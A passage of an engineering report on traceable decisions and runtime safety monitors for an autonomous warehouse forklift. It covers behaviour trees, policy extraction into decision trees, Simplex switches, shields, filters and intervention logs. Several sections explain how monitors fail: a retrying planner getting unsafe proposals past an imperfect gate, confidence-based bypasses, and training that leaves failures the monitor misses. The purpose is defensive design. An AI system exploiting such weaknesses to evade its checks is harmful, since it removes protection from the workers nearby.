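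The proof shortens the investigation. With the original planner, the truck might have failed to recognise the worker, or recognised the worker and continued anyway. With the agent, engineers can rule out the second fault in advance, provided the truck is running the code they checked. They can then concentrate on the network, the cameras and the threshold. If the probability had been 0.45, for instance, they might decide that a threshold of 0.5 was too high.

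To draw conclusions about the world from a proof about an agent's beliefs, engineers have to add assumptions. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, a simulated rescue robot searches a grid of nine squares. The checker proved that if the robot never comes to believe it has seen a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find a person who is there, the researchers also had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person might move to a square the robot has already searched. A safety case can list such assumptions and support each with other evidence. For the cruise control, another research group had already proved that its formula for a safe distance prevents collisions, so the agent's proof could assume that the value of "safe" was correct.

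Some assumptions come from the method itself. The satellite check assumed that reasoning was instantaneous and that beliefs changed only when the agent acted. The forklift travels 10 centimetres in each planning cycle, so its manufacturer would have to show that a belief can't become dangerously out of date between two choices.

### How a tick passes through a behaviour tree

Behaviour trees are a simpler way to organise choices. They first appeared in video games and are now popular in robotics. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2022), in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*, describe how they work. At regular intervals, the root sends a signal called a tick down the branches. Each leaf that receives a tick either checks a condition or performs an action, and returns "success", "failure" or "running".

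Two kinds of node direct the tick. A sequence node ticks its children from left to right and stops as soon as one returns anything other than success. A fallback node also goes from left to right, but it moves on only when a child fails. (The name is unrelated to the forklift's fallback, the controlled stop.) A small tree for the forklift might have a fallback node at the root with three children:

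- a sequence of "Person near?" and "Slow to 1 m/s";
- a sequence of "Route planned?" and "Follow route at 2 m/s";
- the single action "Stop and wait".

With the worker half hidden behind the rack, one tick would travel like this:

1. The root ticks the first sequence, which ticks "Person near?". The probability is only 0.08, so the condition returns failure. The sequence returns failure too, without ticking "Slow to 1 m/s".
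2. The root moves on to the second sequence. "Route planned?" returns success, and "Follow route at 2 m/s" returns running.
3. The root returns running and ends the tick. "Stop and wait" never receives it.

The list of nodes and answers is already a trace of the choice, so nobody has to construct an explanation afterwards. The trace is also small. Each node has one of four states, counting "not ticked", so its state fits in two bits. A tree of 100 nodes therefore needs 25 bytes per tick, compared with about 2 kilobytes for the forklift's full decision record.

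The rest of the record is still necessary, because "failure" could mean that the probability of a person was 0.08 or 0.49. The tree also doesn't score its options, and it didn't compare stopping with driving. It didn't reach "Stop and wait" because that action came last in the list, so the field for options considered should read "not reached".

Biggar and colleagues study reactive designs, which choose an action from the current input alone, so an engineer can replay a choice using only the input from that moment. Their analysis leaves out two common kinds of node. Parallel nodes tick several children at once, which raises difficult questions about timing. Decorator nodes apply any rule the designer chooses to a child's result, which can make the tree hard to read and let past events affect the choice. A manufacturer that uses these nodes can't assume that the published guarantees apply.

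### Changing one branch at a time

A behaviour tree is also easier to modify safely than a network. Biggar and colleagues define a module as a group of nodes that has a fixed interface with the rest of the structure. In a behaviour tree, the modules are exactly the subtrees, because every subtree returns one of the same three values when ticked, however complicated it is inside.

They prove that changing a module affects the rest of the structure no more widely than changing a single action. Engineers who have verified a whole tree can therefore replace one subtree and verify only the replacement. They demonstrate this on the controller of a solar-powered reconnaissance drone, first verifying the whole structure, then repeatedly replacing modules and checking only the new parts.

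If the forklift's manufacturer wants the truck to sound a horn before it slows down for people, only one branch of the tree has to change. The proof for the rest of the tree still holds if the new branch meets the old one's specification. Retraining a planner does not confine the change to one part of it in this way.

The method needs a model of what each action does. If the model of "Slow to 1 m/s" assumes a dry floor, the proof does not apply to a wet one. A local check also does not cover a change to the network behind "Person near?", which changes when the condition succeeds but not the tree itself.

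### Whether people understand a robot better when they see its plan

Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson tested whether a live view of a robot's plan helps people who know nothing about the robot. Their small tracked robot searched a pen for humans, using a reactive plan with six top-level drives. Each drive has a priority and a condition that activates it. For example, "Emergency Avoid" makes the robot back away from a nearby obstacle, and "Sleep" shuts it down temporarily to save its battery. The planner reports when each element of the plan starts, succeeds or fails. Wortham's thesis, *Using other minds* (2018), calls this output a "transparency feed". A display tool uses it to highlight the active parts of the plan.

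*Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) reports two experiments. In the first, 45 people watched a video of the robot, about half of them with the plan displayed beside it. In the second, 55 adults watched the robot itself at a science centre in Bristol, with the display on for some periods and off for others. Participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. In the video experiment, the researcher who marked the answers didn't know which group each answer came from.

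| Measure | Video, no display | Video, display | Live, no display | Live, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of description (out of 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (out of 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

Accuracy rose by more than 80% in both experiments, and the increases are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065 for the video and p = 0.0013 for the live robot). People who saw the display still earned fewer than 60% of the available marks on average. Even some participants with science or engineering degrees badly misread the robot. One thought it might be making a three-dimensional map and preparing to throw something into a bucket. In the live experiment, 89% of those who saw the display said they understood the objective,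 so a display may raise people's confidence more than their understanding.

The live groups also differed in average age (48 without the display and 40 with it), and the researchers didn't assign people to them at random. Because the two experiments agreed, age is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Neither experiment compared the display with another form of help, such as a written summary of the robot's six drives.

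A robot can speak its choices instead of showing them on a screen. Wortham and Rogers tested this in *The Muttering Robot* and found an improvement comparable to that from the visual display. Speech could suit a warehouse, where a worker on foot may not be able to see a screen on the truck.

These studies suggest that readable plans help bystanders predict what a robot will do. They are weaker evidence that such plans help accident investigators, because nobody asked the participants to find a fault. An investigator has more time and training than a museum visitor but must answer a harder question.

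### Copying a network into a decision tree

Agents and behaviour trees require someone to write the rules. For many control problems, training produces better behaviour than anyone can write down, so researchers have looked for ways to train a network and then extract a readable policy from it. The deployed controller uses only the extracted policy.

The best-known method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced. It produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons such as "Is the object closer than 3 metres?" that ends in an action. VIPER works in a loop:

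1. Engineers train a network in the usual way. This is the teacher.
2. The teacher controls the machine, usually in simulation, and the software records each situation along with the teacher's action.
3. VIPER gives each situation a weight according to how costly a mistake there could be.
4. It draws a new data set in which heavily weighted situations appear more often, and fits a decision tree to it.
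5. The tree now controls the machine. For every situation it gets into, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken, and VIPER adds these examples to the data.
6. VIPER repeats steps 3 to 5 many times and keeps the tree that performs best.

The weight of a situation $s$ is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the total reward expected if the teacher stays in control from $s$ onwards. $Q(s,a)$ is the total expected if the machine first takes action $a$ and the teacher then takes over. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst possible action in $s$.

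For the forklift, suppose $V$ is 100 in an empty aisle and the worst action, stopping for no reason, brings the total down to 98, which gives a weight of 2. With a worker in the way, $V$ might be 95, but driving on could bring the total down to −900, which gives a weight of 995. VIPER then draws the situation with the worker about 500 times as often as the empty aisle, so the few branches of a small tree are used where the choice of action matters most.

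Step 5 is there because a tree that copies the teacher imperfectly will drift into situations the teacher never encountered. If the forklift's tree steers slightly too far left, it needs examples of how to recover. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) later found that trees and other small policies did better on both simple control problems and simulated robots when their training data came from their own runs as well as the teacher's.

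In 2018, VIPER matched its teachers on several small problems. For cart-pole, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright, a tree with a single comparison and two possible actions earned the maximum reward. For Pong, a tree of 769 nodes got a perfect score of 21, while an earlier method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. The tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, so it didn't have to extract them from the screen. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it needed 9,757 nodes.

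Bastani and colleagues also used the trees for verification. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree of 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 trial games. They then used an automatic solver to find a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. They found the branch responsible, added a corrective node to the top of the tree, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

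The trained network didn't fail from that starting position, so the conversion to a tree had introduced the fault. But the researchers couldn't find out whether the network failed from other positions. A manufacturer that replaces its planner with a tree therefore has to test the tree itself and can't rely on test hours driven by the network.

### How trees compare with networks now

VIPER may not find the best tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees can be larger than necessary for their performance. According to *SPOT* (2025), finding the best tree is in general NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem. When a tree performs badly, engineers often can't tell whether the task is unsuitable for trees or the search missed a good one.

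Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied ten trained networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves, the end points that hold the actions. A selection of their results shows how much depends on the task (higher scores are better):

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Drive a car out of a valley | −101 | −102 |
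| Simulated swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Land a spacecraft, engines on or off | 149 | 233 |
| Land a spacecraft, variable thrust | 262 | 236 |
| Simulated running robot (half-cheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Simulated two-legged walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |

In one landing task, the tree scored higher than its teacher network, perhaps because the simpler policy generalised better. It achieved only 56% of the network's score on the running robot and 46% on the walker. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on tree size probably caused these lower scores.

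Whether such a loss counts as failure depends on the requirement. Ringer and Tokic regard the walker task as solved at a score of 1,500, which their tree exceeds, but Kohler and colleagues set the threshold at 2,000, which the same tree doesn't reach. For a forklift, an average score isn't a suitable requirement, because a tree that takes 5% longer to reach the dock may be acceptable, while one that saves time but brakes late once a month isn't.

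Kohler and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with about 40,000 small policies copied from networks. The policies included ordinary decision trees, trees that combine several inputs in one comparison, simple linear formulas and very small networks. No type was best on every task. In the spacecraft task, a small network offered the best balance of readability and score, and in Pong a tree did. In Seaquest, a game whose state takes 180 numbers to describe, none of the policies reached the target score. The trees had at most a few hundred leaves, so a larger tree might still succeed, but it would be harder to read.

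### Reading one path or the whole tree

Whether a tree policy with 1,024 leaves is readable depends on what the reader needs to do. Kohler and colleagues distinguish working out how a policy reaches one action from reading the policy as a whole.

Even a large tree is manageable when only one action has to be traced. In a balanced tree of 1,024 leaves, each decision takes ten comparisons, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. An investigator of the forklift's braking could read those ten and ignore the rest. Someone reading the whole policy may be better served by a small network, which Kohler and colleagues found can be more compact than a tree with a similar number of parameters. They used computing time and program size as stand-ins for human effort, so the finding still needs to be tested with people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a user study in which people found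 decision trees more interpretable than a neural network.

Engineers can also shorten a tree by pruning it. Ringer and Tokic's method counts how often the policy uses each branch, removes the least-used ones and runs the policy again. If the reward falls too far, the method restores them. It records every simplification and its effect on the score. In the landing task with variable thrust, the full tree of 1,024 leaves scored 236 on average. The score was 138 with 116 leaves, but 206 with 32. Scores varied a great deal from one landing to the next, so part of this fall and rise may be noise.

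This kind of pruning is risky for a safety-related controller. The branch that handles a half-hidden worker may be one of the least used in the tree. If the test runs contain no such worker, removing that branch does not lower the reward, and the method will accept the change. The manufacturer should therefore protect any branch that a safety requirement depends on, or include staged emergencies in every test run.

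### Policies written as programs

The readable policy can be an ordinary computer program instead of a tree, and a language model can write it. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to write programs that land a simulated spacecraft. Their software ran each program, selected the better ones and returned them to the model with information about their failures. After about 200 requests, the best program was 59 lines long and landed successfully in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for a network trained on a similar amount of simulated experience.

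The program's average reward was lower, at 144 against 214, because its failures were worse. The comparison of success rates is also unreliable. The researchers scored each program on ten landings, and if the percentages come from samples of that size, the success rates differ by a single landing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well write better controllers.

The published excerpt shows reviewers that the program divides the descent into three height bands and allows a lower falling speed in each successive band. They can also see that, high above the ground, the program checks the falling speed before the tilt. If the craft is falling fast and leaning over, the program fires the main engine first, which could push the craft sideways. The excerpt is simplified, and the full program may handle this case, but a reviewer can quickly spot the possible problem and write a test for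 it. Reviewers cannot inspect the rival network's roughly 10,000 parameters in this way.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, also show images of the program's behaviour to the language model so that it can identify what went wrong. Their programs performed about as well as a trained network at landing the spacecraft and at driving a racing car from camera-like images. The software stores each version of the program with its score, evidence of its behaviour and a short statement of the idea behind it. This provides a useful history of the design, but the statement is only the language model's summary, so it could read "slow down before bends" when the code that controls the car does something else.

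Readable code can still contain arbitrary numbers. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) points out that earlier methods leave the language model to guess values such as thresholds, which often leads to poor performance. The paper instead uses the model to write the structure and a numerical search to tune the values. For a safety case, someone still has to justify the numbers that matter. If the code says "slow down if a person is closer than 3 metres", an assessor will want to know why the threshold isn't 4 metres, and the search result is a weak justification unless braking tests support it.

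### When the readable policy is worth the loss

The best argument for a readable policy is that it is the controller. If a decision tree drives the truck, the comparisons on the path through the tree selected the action. A tree that only imitates the planner can be wrong about the braking under investigation. *SPOT* makes the same case for readable policies over explanations added afterwards, which can be incomplete or misleading.

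This guarantee covers only the step from inputs to action. Suppose the tree contains the comparison "probability of a person above 0.5", but the network that supplies the probability has learned to detect yellow vests. The trace will correctly show that the value was 0.08 and that the truck therefore carried on, but nothing in the tree will reveal that the label "person" is wrong. A tree copied from a network also reproduces that network's mistakes without explaining where they came from.

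How much performance the manufacturer gives up depends on which part of the job the tree does. In the published comparisons, trees did well when a few numbers described the situation and there were few possible actions. They lost the most performance on robots with several joints to coordinate, and none of the small policies could handle the 180 numbers in Seaquest. Choosing whether the forklift should carry on, slow down or stop resembles the easier tasks, as long as other software first reduces the scene to a few quantities such as free distance, speed, load and the probability that a person is present. Describing the positions and velocities of twenty moving objects in a crowded aisle takes at least 80 numbers, which makes that task more like Seaquest.

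A sensible design for the forklift would therefore use a network to recognise people, a verified agent or tree to choose the manoeuvre, and conventional control to steer and brake. The manufacturer could compare this design with the original planner in the same staged encounters, counting late stops and near misses as well as deliveries per hour. If the readable version is as safe and only slightly slower, the easier tracing probably justifies the lower speed. The manufacturer shouldn't accept it if it stops too late in crowded aisles, because easier tracing doesn't justify more injuries.

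## Recording what the safety modules did

Even the readable design uses a neural network to recognize people, so the forklift needs a safety module whichever planner it has. When the module overrules the planner, a record that ends with the planner's proposal describes an action the forklift didn't take. Over months of driving, the interventions also provide evidence of how well the planner works, usually long before anyone gets hurt.

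### The parts of a safety module

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety module into three parts: the fallback, a monitor that checks whether a proposed action would preserve safety, and an intervention scheme that determines what happens when an action fails the check. The machine stays safe if it starts in a state the fallback can handle and the module rejects every action that would lead to a state the fallback cannot handle.

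The monitor therefore has to look ahead. A stationary truck 10 centimetres from a rack is in no danger, while a fast one 1.7 metres away may already be bound to hit it. What matters is the margin that would remain after a full stop:

$$h = d - vt - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $d$ is the free distance ahead, $v$ the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes bite, and $a$ the braking deceleration. Suppose the forklift is carrying a heavy load towards a pallet that someone left in the aisle. Its speed is 2 m/s, the delay is 0.2 seconds and the brakes manage 1.5 m/s². It needs 0.4 metres before the brakes bite and 1.33 metres to slow down. (In the earlier stop beside the rack it had a lighter load and needed less room.)

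| Cycle | Free distance | Margin now | Margin one cycle later if the truck carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 m | 0.17 m | 0.07 m |
| 2 | 1.8 m | 0.07 m | −0.03 m |

The module can pass the proposal in the first cycle. It must act in the second cycle, although the margin is still positive, because if it waited one more cycle, the truck would hit the pallet at about 0.3 m/s.

The formula applies to stationary objects. The truck takes 1.5 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1 m/s covers 1.5 metres in that time, so a module that protects people must also subtract that distance.

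### Switch, shield or filter

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, switches between two controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes its components: an advanced controller without a safety proof, a trusted controller with one, and a decision module. The proof covers a set of states from which the trusted controller is guaranteed to recover. The advanced controller drives until continuing would risk taking the machine outside that set. The decision module then switches to the trusted controller, and switches back after the machine has recovered. On the forklift, the set contains every combination of distance and speed with a margin of at least zero, and the trusted controller is the controlled stop.

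Engineers usually have to approximate this set. If they make it too large, the switch can come too late, and if they make it too small, the advanced controller gets little use. Jäger and colleagues reduce the problem by calculating several sets in advance and selecting among them while the machine runs. They tried this on a wheeled robot whose advanced controller had learned to drive by imitation. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots whose software includes large general-purpose AI models.

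A shield works on a list of separate actions. For each state, engineers calculate which actions could lead to a state with no safe way out, and the shield removes those actions. At 1.8 metres, the forklift's planner could carry on, slow to 1 m/s or stop. The shield removes "carry on". The planner can still select "slow to 1 m/s" because it begins with the same braking as a stop. If the pallet is still there when the forklift has slowed down, the shield soon removes "slow to 1 m/s" too.

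A filter changes a continuous command, such as an acceleration, as little as possible. It relies on a control barrier condition, which limits how fast the margin may shrink:

$$\dot{h}(x,u) = \langle \nabla h(x), f(x,u) \rangle \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

- $x$ is the state, which for the forklift means the distance $d$ and the speed $v$.
- $u$ is the command, here the acceleration, which is negative during braking.
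- $f(x,u)$ is the rate at which each part of the state changes under that command. The distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $u$.
- $\nabla h(x)$, the gradient, is the change in the margin for a small change in each part of the state.
- The angle brackets mean "multiply the matching entries and add the results", which gives $\dot{h}$, the rate of change of the margin.
- $\alpha$ is a function that is zero at zero and increases with the margin. Engineers choose it.

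A large margin may shrink quickly. At zero it may not shrink at all, so it can't become negative. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the command $u_p$ that the planner proposed:

$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_p \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

For the forklift, the condition becomes

$$-v - \left(t + \frac{v}{a}\right)u \ge -\alpha(h)$$

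Suppose engineers choose $\alpha(h) = 10h$, and the planner proposes to hold the speed at 2 m/s, so that $u_p = 0$. The filter does not change this until the margin falls to 0.2 metres. At 0.17 metres it brakes at 0.22 m/s², and at 0.07 metres it would brake at 0.87 m/s². It therefore starts braking earlier and more gently than the switch. This simple version includes the brake delay in the margin but assumes the brakes respond at once, so a real filter needs a more accurate $f$.

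The two papers disagree about which design is prone to chatter, meaning rapid switching between the original and the corrected command. Wang and colleagues associate it with switches and describe filters as smooth. Jäger and colleagues attribute it to filters, because small fluctuations near the limit can turn the constraint on and off. Both mechanisms are plausible, so engineers should look for alternating verdicts in logs from the actual machine.

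The designs also need different records. For a switch, the record must show which controller was in control at every moment. A filter may alter the command slightly in hundreds of cycles, so the record needs the size of each change, and somebody has to decide how large a change counts as an intervention. Shields that act before the planner chooses are the hardest to log, because the planner never proposes the removed action. The record must therefore list the removed actions with the planner's scores for them. Otherwise, a planner that ranks "carry on" first in every blocked aisle will appear to have made no errors.

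### The record of one stop

With a Simplex switch, the stop in front of the pallet should leave a record like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Carry on at 2 m/s |
| Measurements | Free distance 1.80 m (front scanner, no faults reported); speed 2.0 m/s |
| Assumptions | Delay 0.2 s; braking 1.5 m/s² |
| Margin | 0.07 m now; −0.03 m after one more cycle |
| Verdict | Rejected: too little room to stop |
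| Replacement | Controlled stop |
| Outcome | Stationary after 1.5 s, 0.11 m from the object |
| Hand-back | Planner in control again after 9.4 s, automatically, when the path had been clear for 2 s |

A reviewer can recalculate the margin from the measurements and assumptions, then compare it with the outcome. The predicted gap was 0.07 metres and the actual gap was 0.11, so the brakes were slightly better than assumed. If the gap had been 0.02 metres, there would still have been no accident to count, but the braking would have been only about 1.45 m/s², and a mechanic should look at the truck before its brakes get worse.

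The hand-back needs its own rule because the margin turns positive again just before the truck comes to rest. If the planner regained control then, it could propose driving on, and the truck would creep towards the pallet in a series of jerks. Requiring two seconds of clear path before the hand-back prevents this. The record should also distinguish an automatic hand-back from one triggered by a supervisor pressing "resume".

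Two details can cause errors in automated log analysis. During the first 0.2 seconds of the stop, the calculated margin drops to −0.33 metres because the formula keeps subtracting the delay after it has begun. A search for negative margins would therefore flag every successful stop, unless the record separately stores the margin at the moment of the decision. The planner may also keep proposing 2 m/s during all 30 cycles of the stop. This produces 30 rejected proposals but only one intervention, so the specification has to define which to count.

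### Interventions as evidence

Suppose the planner makes one unsafe proposal in 10 hours of driving, meaning one that would cause an accident if nothing stopped it, and the module catches 99.9% of them. Then the planner gets worse and its error rate doubles. Over 1,000 hours, the expected figures are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 100 | 200 |
| Interventions | about 100 | about 200 |
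| Accidents | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of no accident at all | 90% | 82% |

A manufacturer that counts only accidents will probably see none in either case, but it can detect the change by counting interventions. If interventions occur independently, a count of 100 varies by about 10 in either direction by chance, so a count near 200 clearly indicates a change. One truck collects this evidence in three months. Accumulating as many accidents as there are interventions in 1,000 hours would take about a million hours, which limits outcome testing.

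The comparison works only if everything except the planner stays the same. Interventions can rise because the warehouse is busier or because the scanner has started registering dust as an object. They can fall because the planner has improved, the scanner has lost sensitivity, or someone has reduced the safety margin. Engineers should therefore first check the versions and settings in the decision records, then compare interventions per encounter as well as per hour.

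Interventions are also useful for development. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) recommends feeding new situations that monitors detect back into the training data. This is sensible, but it can change how well the module works.

### When the catch rate changes

A figure such as 99.9% describes a module together with a particular planner. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested how such a figure changes as the learned part improves. They trained a network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages during training. A separate monitor, written as ordinary code, measured the distance to obstacles with its own laser sensor and could trigger emergency braking.

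Each version drove 2,400 trips without the monitor. The researchers then replayed the same trips with the monitor running, and let it brake during the last two seconds before each crash. This told them exactly which crashes the monitor could prevent. The results for the second and fifth versions include:

| Traffic | Measure | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Crashes per km, network alone | 0.50 | 0.29 |
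| Normal | Share the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Normal | Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | Crashes per km, network alone | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Twice the vehicles | Share the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Twice the vehicles | Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the later network had 26% fewer crashes on its own but 18% more with the monitor. Training had mostly removed the kinds of crash that the monitor could have prevented. Assuming that the monitor's catch rate with version 2 also held for version 5 would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

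The simulated car was far worse than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that this can happen, without estimating how often it does. A newer experiment found the same shift, but with a better outcome. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to place a cube in a tray, while an unchanging AI model judged from camera images whether each attempt had succeeded. Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Among failures in which the arm was still holding the cube in the air, the share that the model wrongly accepted rose from 31.1% to 50.0%.

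This happened because, after training, the arm more often held the cube below the rim of the tray, which could hide the gap underneath from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 such failures below the rim and none of 160 above it. But failures of this type had become so rare that the undetected ones fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of failures missed and the number missed per attempt.

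Suppose that retraining halves the forklift planner's errors to one in 20 hours, while the module's catch rate falls from 99.9% to 99.7%. The expected number of accidents in 1,000 hours rises from 0.1 to 0.15, even though the manufacturer sees interventions drop from 100 to 50, which looks like progress. Retraining on logged interventions could make this pattern more likely, because those logs contain only the errors that the module caught. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether it does. After each retraining, the manufacturer should measure the catch rate again in staged encounters, including ones that are difficult for the module, such as a load that sticks out above the scanner's beam.

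### Leaving the planner out of the safety case

Retesting the planner and module together after every update is expensive. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when a manufacturer can avoid it. In the paper's scheme, every action has to pass a certified gate, and the safety case covers the gate and the fallback but not the planner. Simplex switches, shields and filters are special cases of this scheme.

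They begin with a type of gate that doesn't work. It tests each proposal separately and wrongly admits 5% of the unsafe ones. If the planner tries again after every rejection, it gets more chances to slip through. When all its proposals are unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the probability that one of 10 gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

With 50 attempts it is 0.92. Many modern planners routinely generate several candidates or retry, so this effect can arise even if nobody designed the planner to exploit it.

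A sound gate instead works out the whole set of allowed actions without relying on anything the planner reports. The gate fails if this set contains even one unsafe action. The first part of the theorem covers the worst possible planner, including one that knows the true situation and can exploit every error. The probability that such a planner gets an unsafe proposal executed is exactly the probability that the gate's set contains one. The second part adds up the risk over $N$ decisions:

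$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k + \eta$$

Here $p_k$ is an upper limit on the probability that the gate fails at decision $k$, and $\eta$ is an upper limit on the probability that the advance proofs, including the one for the fallback, don't hold. The formula doesn't include the planner, so the manufacturer can retrain or replace it without changing the overall limit, and a bad planner only makes the truck stop more often.

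The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The planner has no other route to the brakes or the motor. A rule that waives the check when the planner reports high confidence counts as a bypass.
- Engineers have shown in advance that the truck stays safe if it takes only allowed actions and otherwise uses the fallback.
- The limits $p_k$ hold for every possible planner, not only for the one in the tests.

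The last condition explains the apparent contradiction between Wan and colleagues' conclusion and Terrosi's experiment. The simulated car's monitor had no worst-case guarantee, and its 76% was an average over the crashes that one network happened to cause. If the forklift's 99.9% comes from tests with one planner, it is the same kind of average, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The sum also grows quickly. At 20 decisions a second, the forklift makes 72,000 an hour. Even if the gate's limit is one failure in a billion decisions, the hourly total is 7.2 in 100,000, which is 720 times the target of one in 10 million. The true risk may be much lower, because errors tend to occur in clusters, but engineers can claim in the safety case only what the proof supports. Wan and colleagues recommend making the check a fixed calculation with no random element, such as the margin formula. The uncertainty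 then lies in the estimate of the forklift's situation, and engineers can try to limit the error in that estimate over the whole period at once.

### What a gate cannot settle

A worker standing behind a rack and an empty space behind the rack may look the same to the scanner. A further theorem by Wan and colleagues shows what this costs:

$$p + q + \delta \ge 1$$

For the forklift, $p$ is the highest acceptable probability that the gate allows full speed when the worker is there, and $q$ is the probability that it refuses full speed when nobody is there. $\delta$ measures how well the sensor data distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the manufacturer accepts a $p$ of 0.01, then $q$ is at least 0.89. The truck would have to refuse full speed at 89% or more of the empty rack ends, whatever the gate's design.

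The manufacturer can still make the truck safe by fencing off the space behind the racks so that nobody can be there, or by allowing only actions that are safe in both situations, such as slowing down before every rack end. If no such action exists, the truck has to use the fallback. A better view of the area, perhaps from a ceiling camera, would increase $\delta$ and let the truck drive faster.

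A gate also enforces only the requirement it checks. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated vehicle faulty orders, such as skipping a checkpoint or crossing a restricted zone. In 108 runs, a Simplex module that checked for collisions detected none of these faults, and the vehicle completed its mission in 44% of runs, the same as with no module. A monitor that also predicted mission progress had a detection rate of 59% and raised completion to 73%. Similarly, a gate that checks only stopping distance would let the forklift drive slowly into a walkway closed to trucks.

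Existing standards allow a limited version of the idea. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that under IEC 61508, a manufacturer can treat a learned component as not safety-related if the module that monitors it is sufficiently independent. Engineers must also analyse failures that could affect both the module and the component, and remove their basic causes. The module must then meet the safety integrity level that would otherwise have applied to the learned component.

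The gate-only safety case seems sound for a narrow claim, such as that a truck will stop short of any stationary object the scanner can detect. To enforce "slow down when people are near", the gate would need a certified way to recognise people. The manufacturer also still needs the intervention records as evidence that the actual trucks have good brakes and that nothing bypasses the gate, because the proof depends on both.

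### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose the planner and the scanner each overlook one person in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Now suppose that in one encounter out of 10,000, thick dust blinds the cameras and the scanner together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Both then miss the person at least once in 10,000 encounters, at least 100 times as often as if they failed independently. Better training for clear conditions barely changes that figure.

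A safety module can also fail together with the planner if it takes its distances from the planner's list of detected objects instead of reading a sensor itself. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), traditional monitors often assume that the perception system's account of the surroundings is correct. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby set out the view that nobody can assure the accuracy of such an account when machine learning produces it, which undermines any module that depends on it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that shared training data can also be enough to cause a joint failure. For example, two networks trained on the same pictures may both fail to recognise a worker in an unusual posture.

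The planner's own confidence isn't an independent check either. Adelard distinguishes between monitors of the surroundings, monitors of the AI's outputs and monitors of its internal state. Monitors of internal state are nearly always part of the AI or dependent on its outputs, so they have many of the same weaknesses. Adelard also warns against treating a reported confidence as a probability. The planner's figure of 0.08 for the half-hidden worker is therefore poor evidence that the aisle was empty.

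Separate sensors help, but they don't guarantee independent failures. The monitor in Terrosi's experiment had its own laser sensor and still prevented a smaller share of crashes as the network improved.

Common-cause failures are difficult to find in the records because an object that both parts miss produces no intervention. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) recommends that evaluations report missed interventions and false "safe" verdicts separately from how well the machine does its job. The forklift's record should store the module's distance reading and the planner's scene estimate separately, along with the health of each sensor. The forklift could also drive towards a test board at the start of every shift. If the module doesn't intervene, staff know something is wrong before the forklift meets a person.

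### Needless stops, conflicts and bad fallbacks

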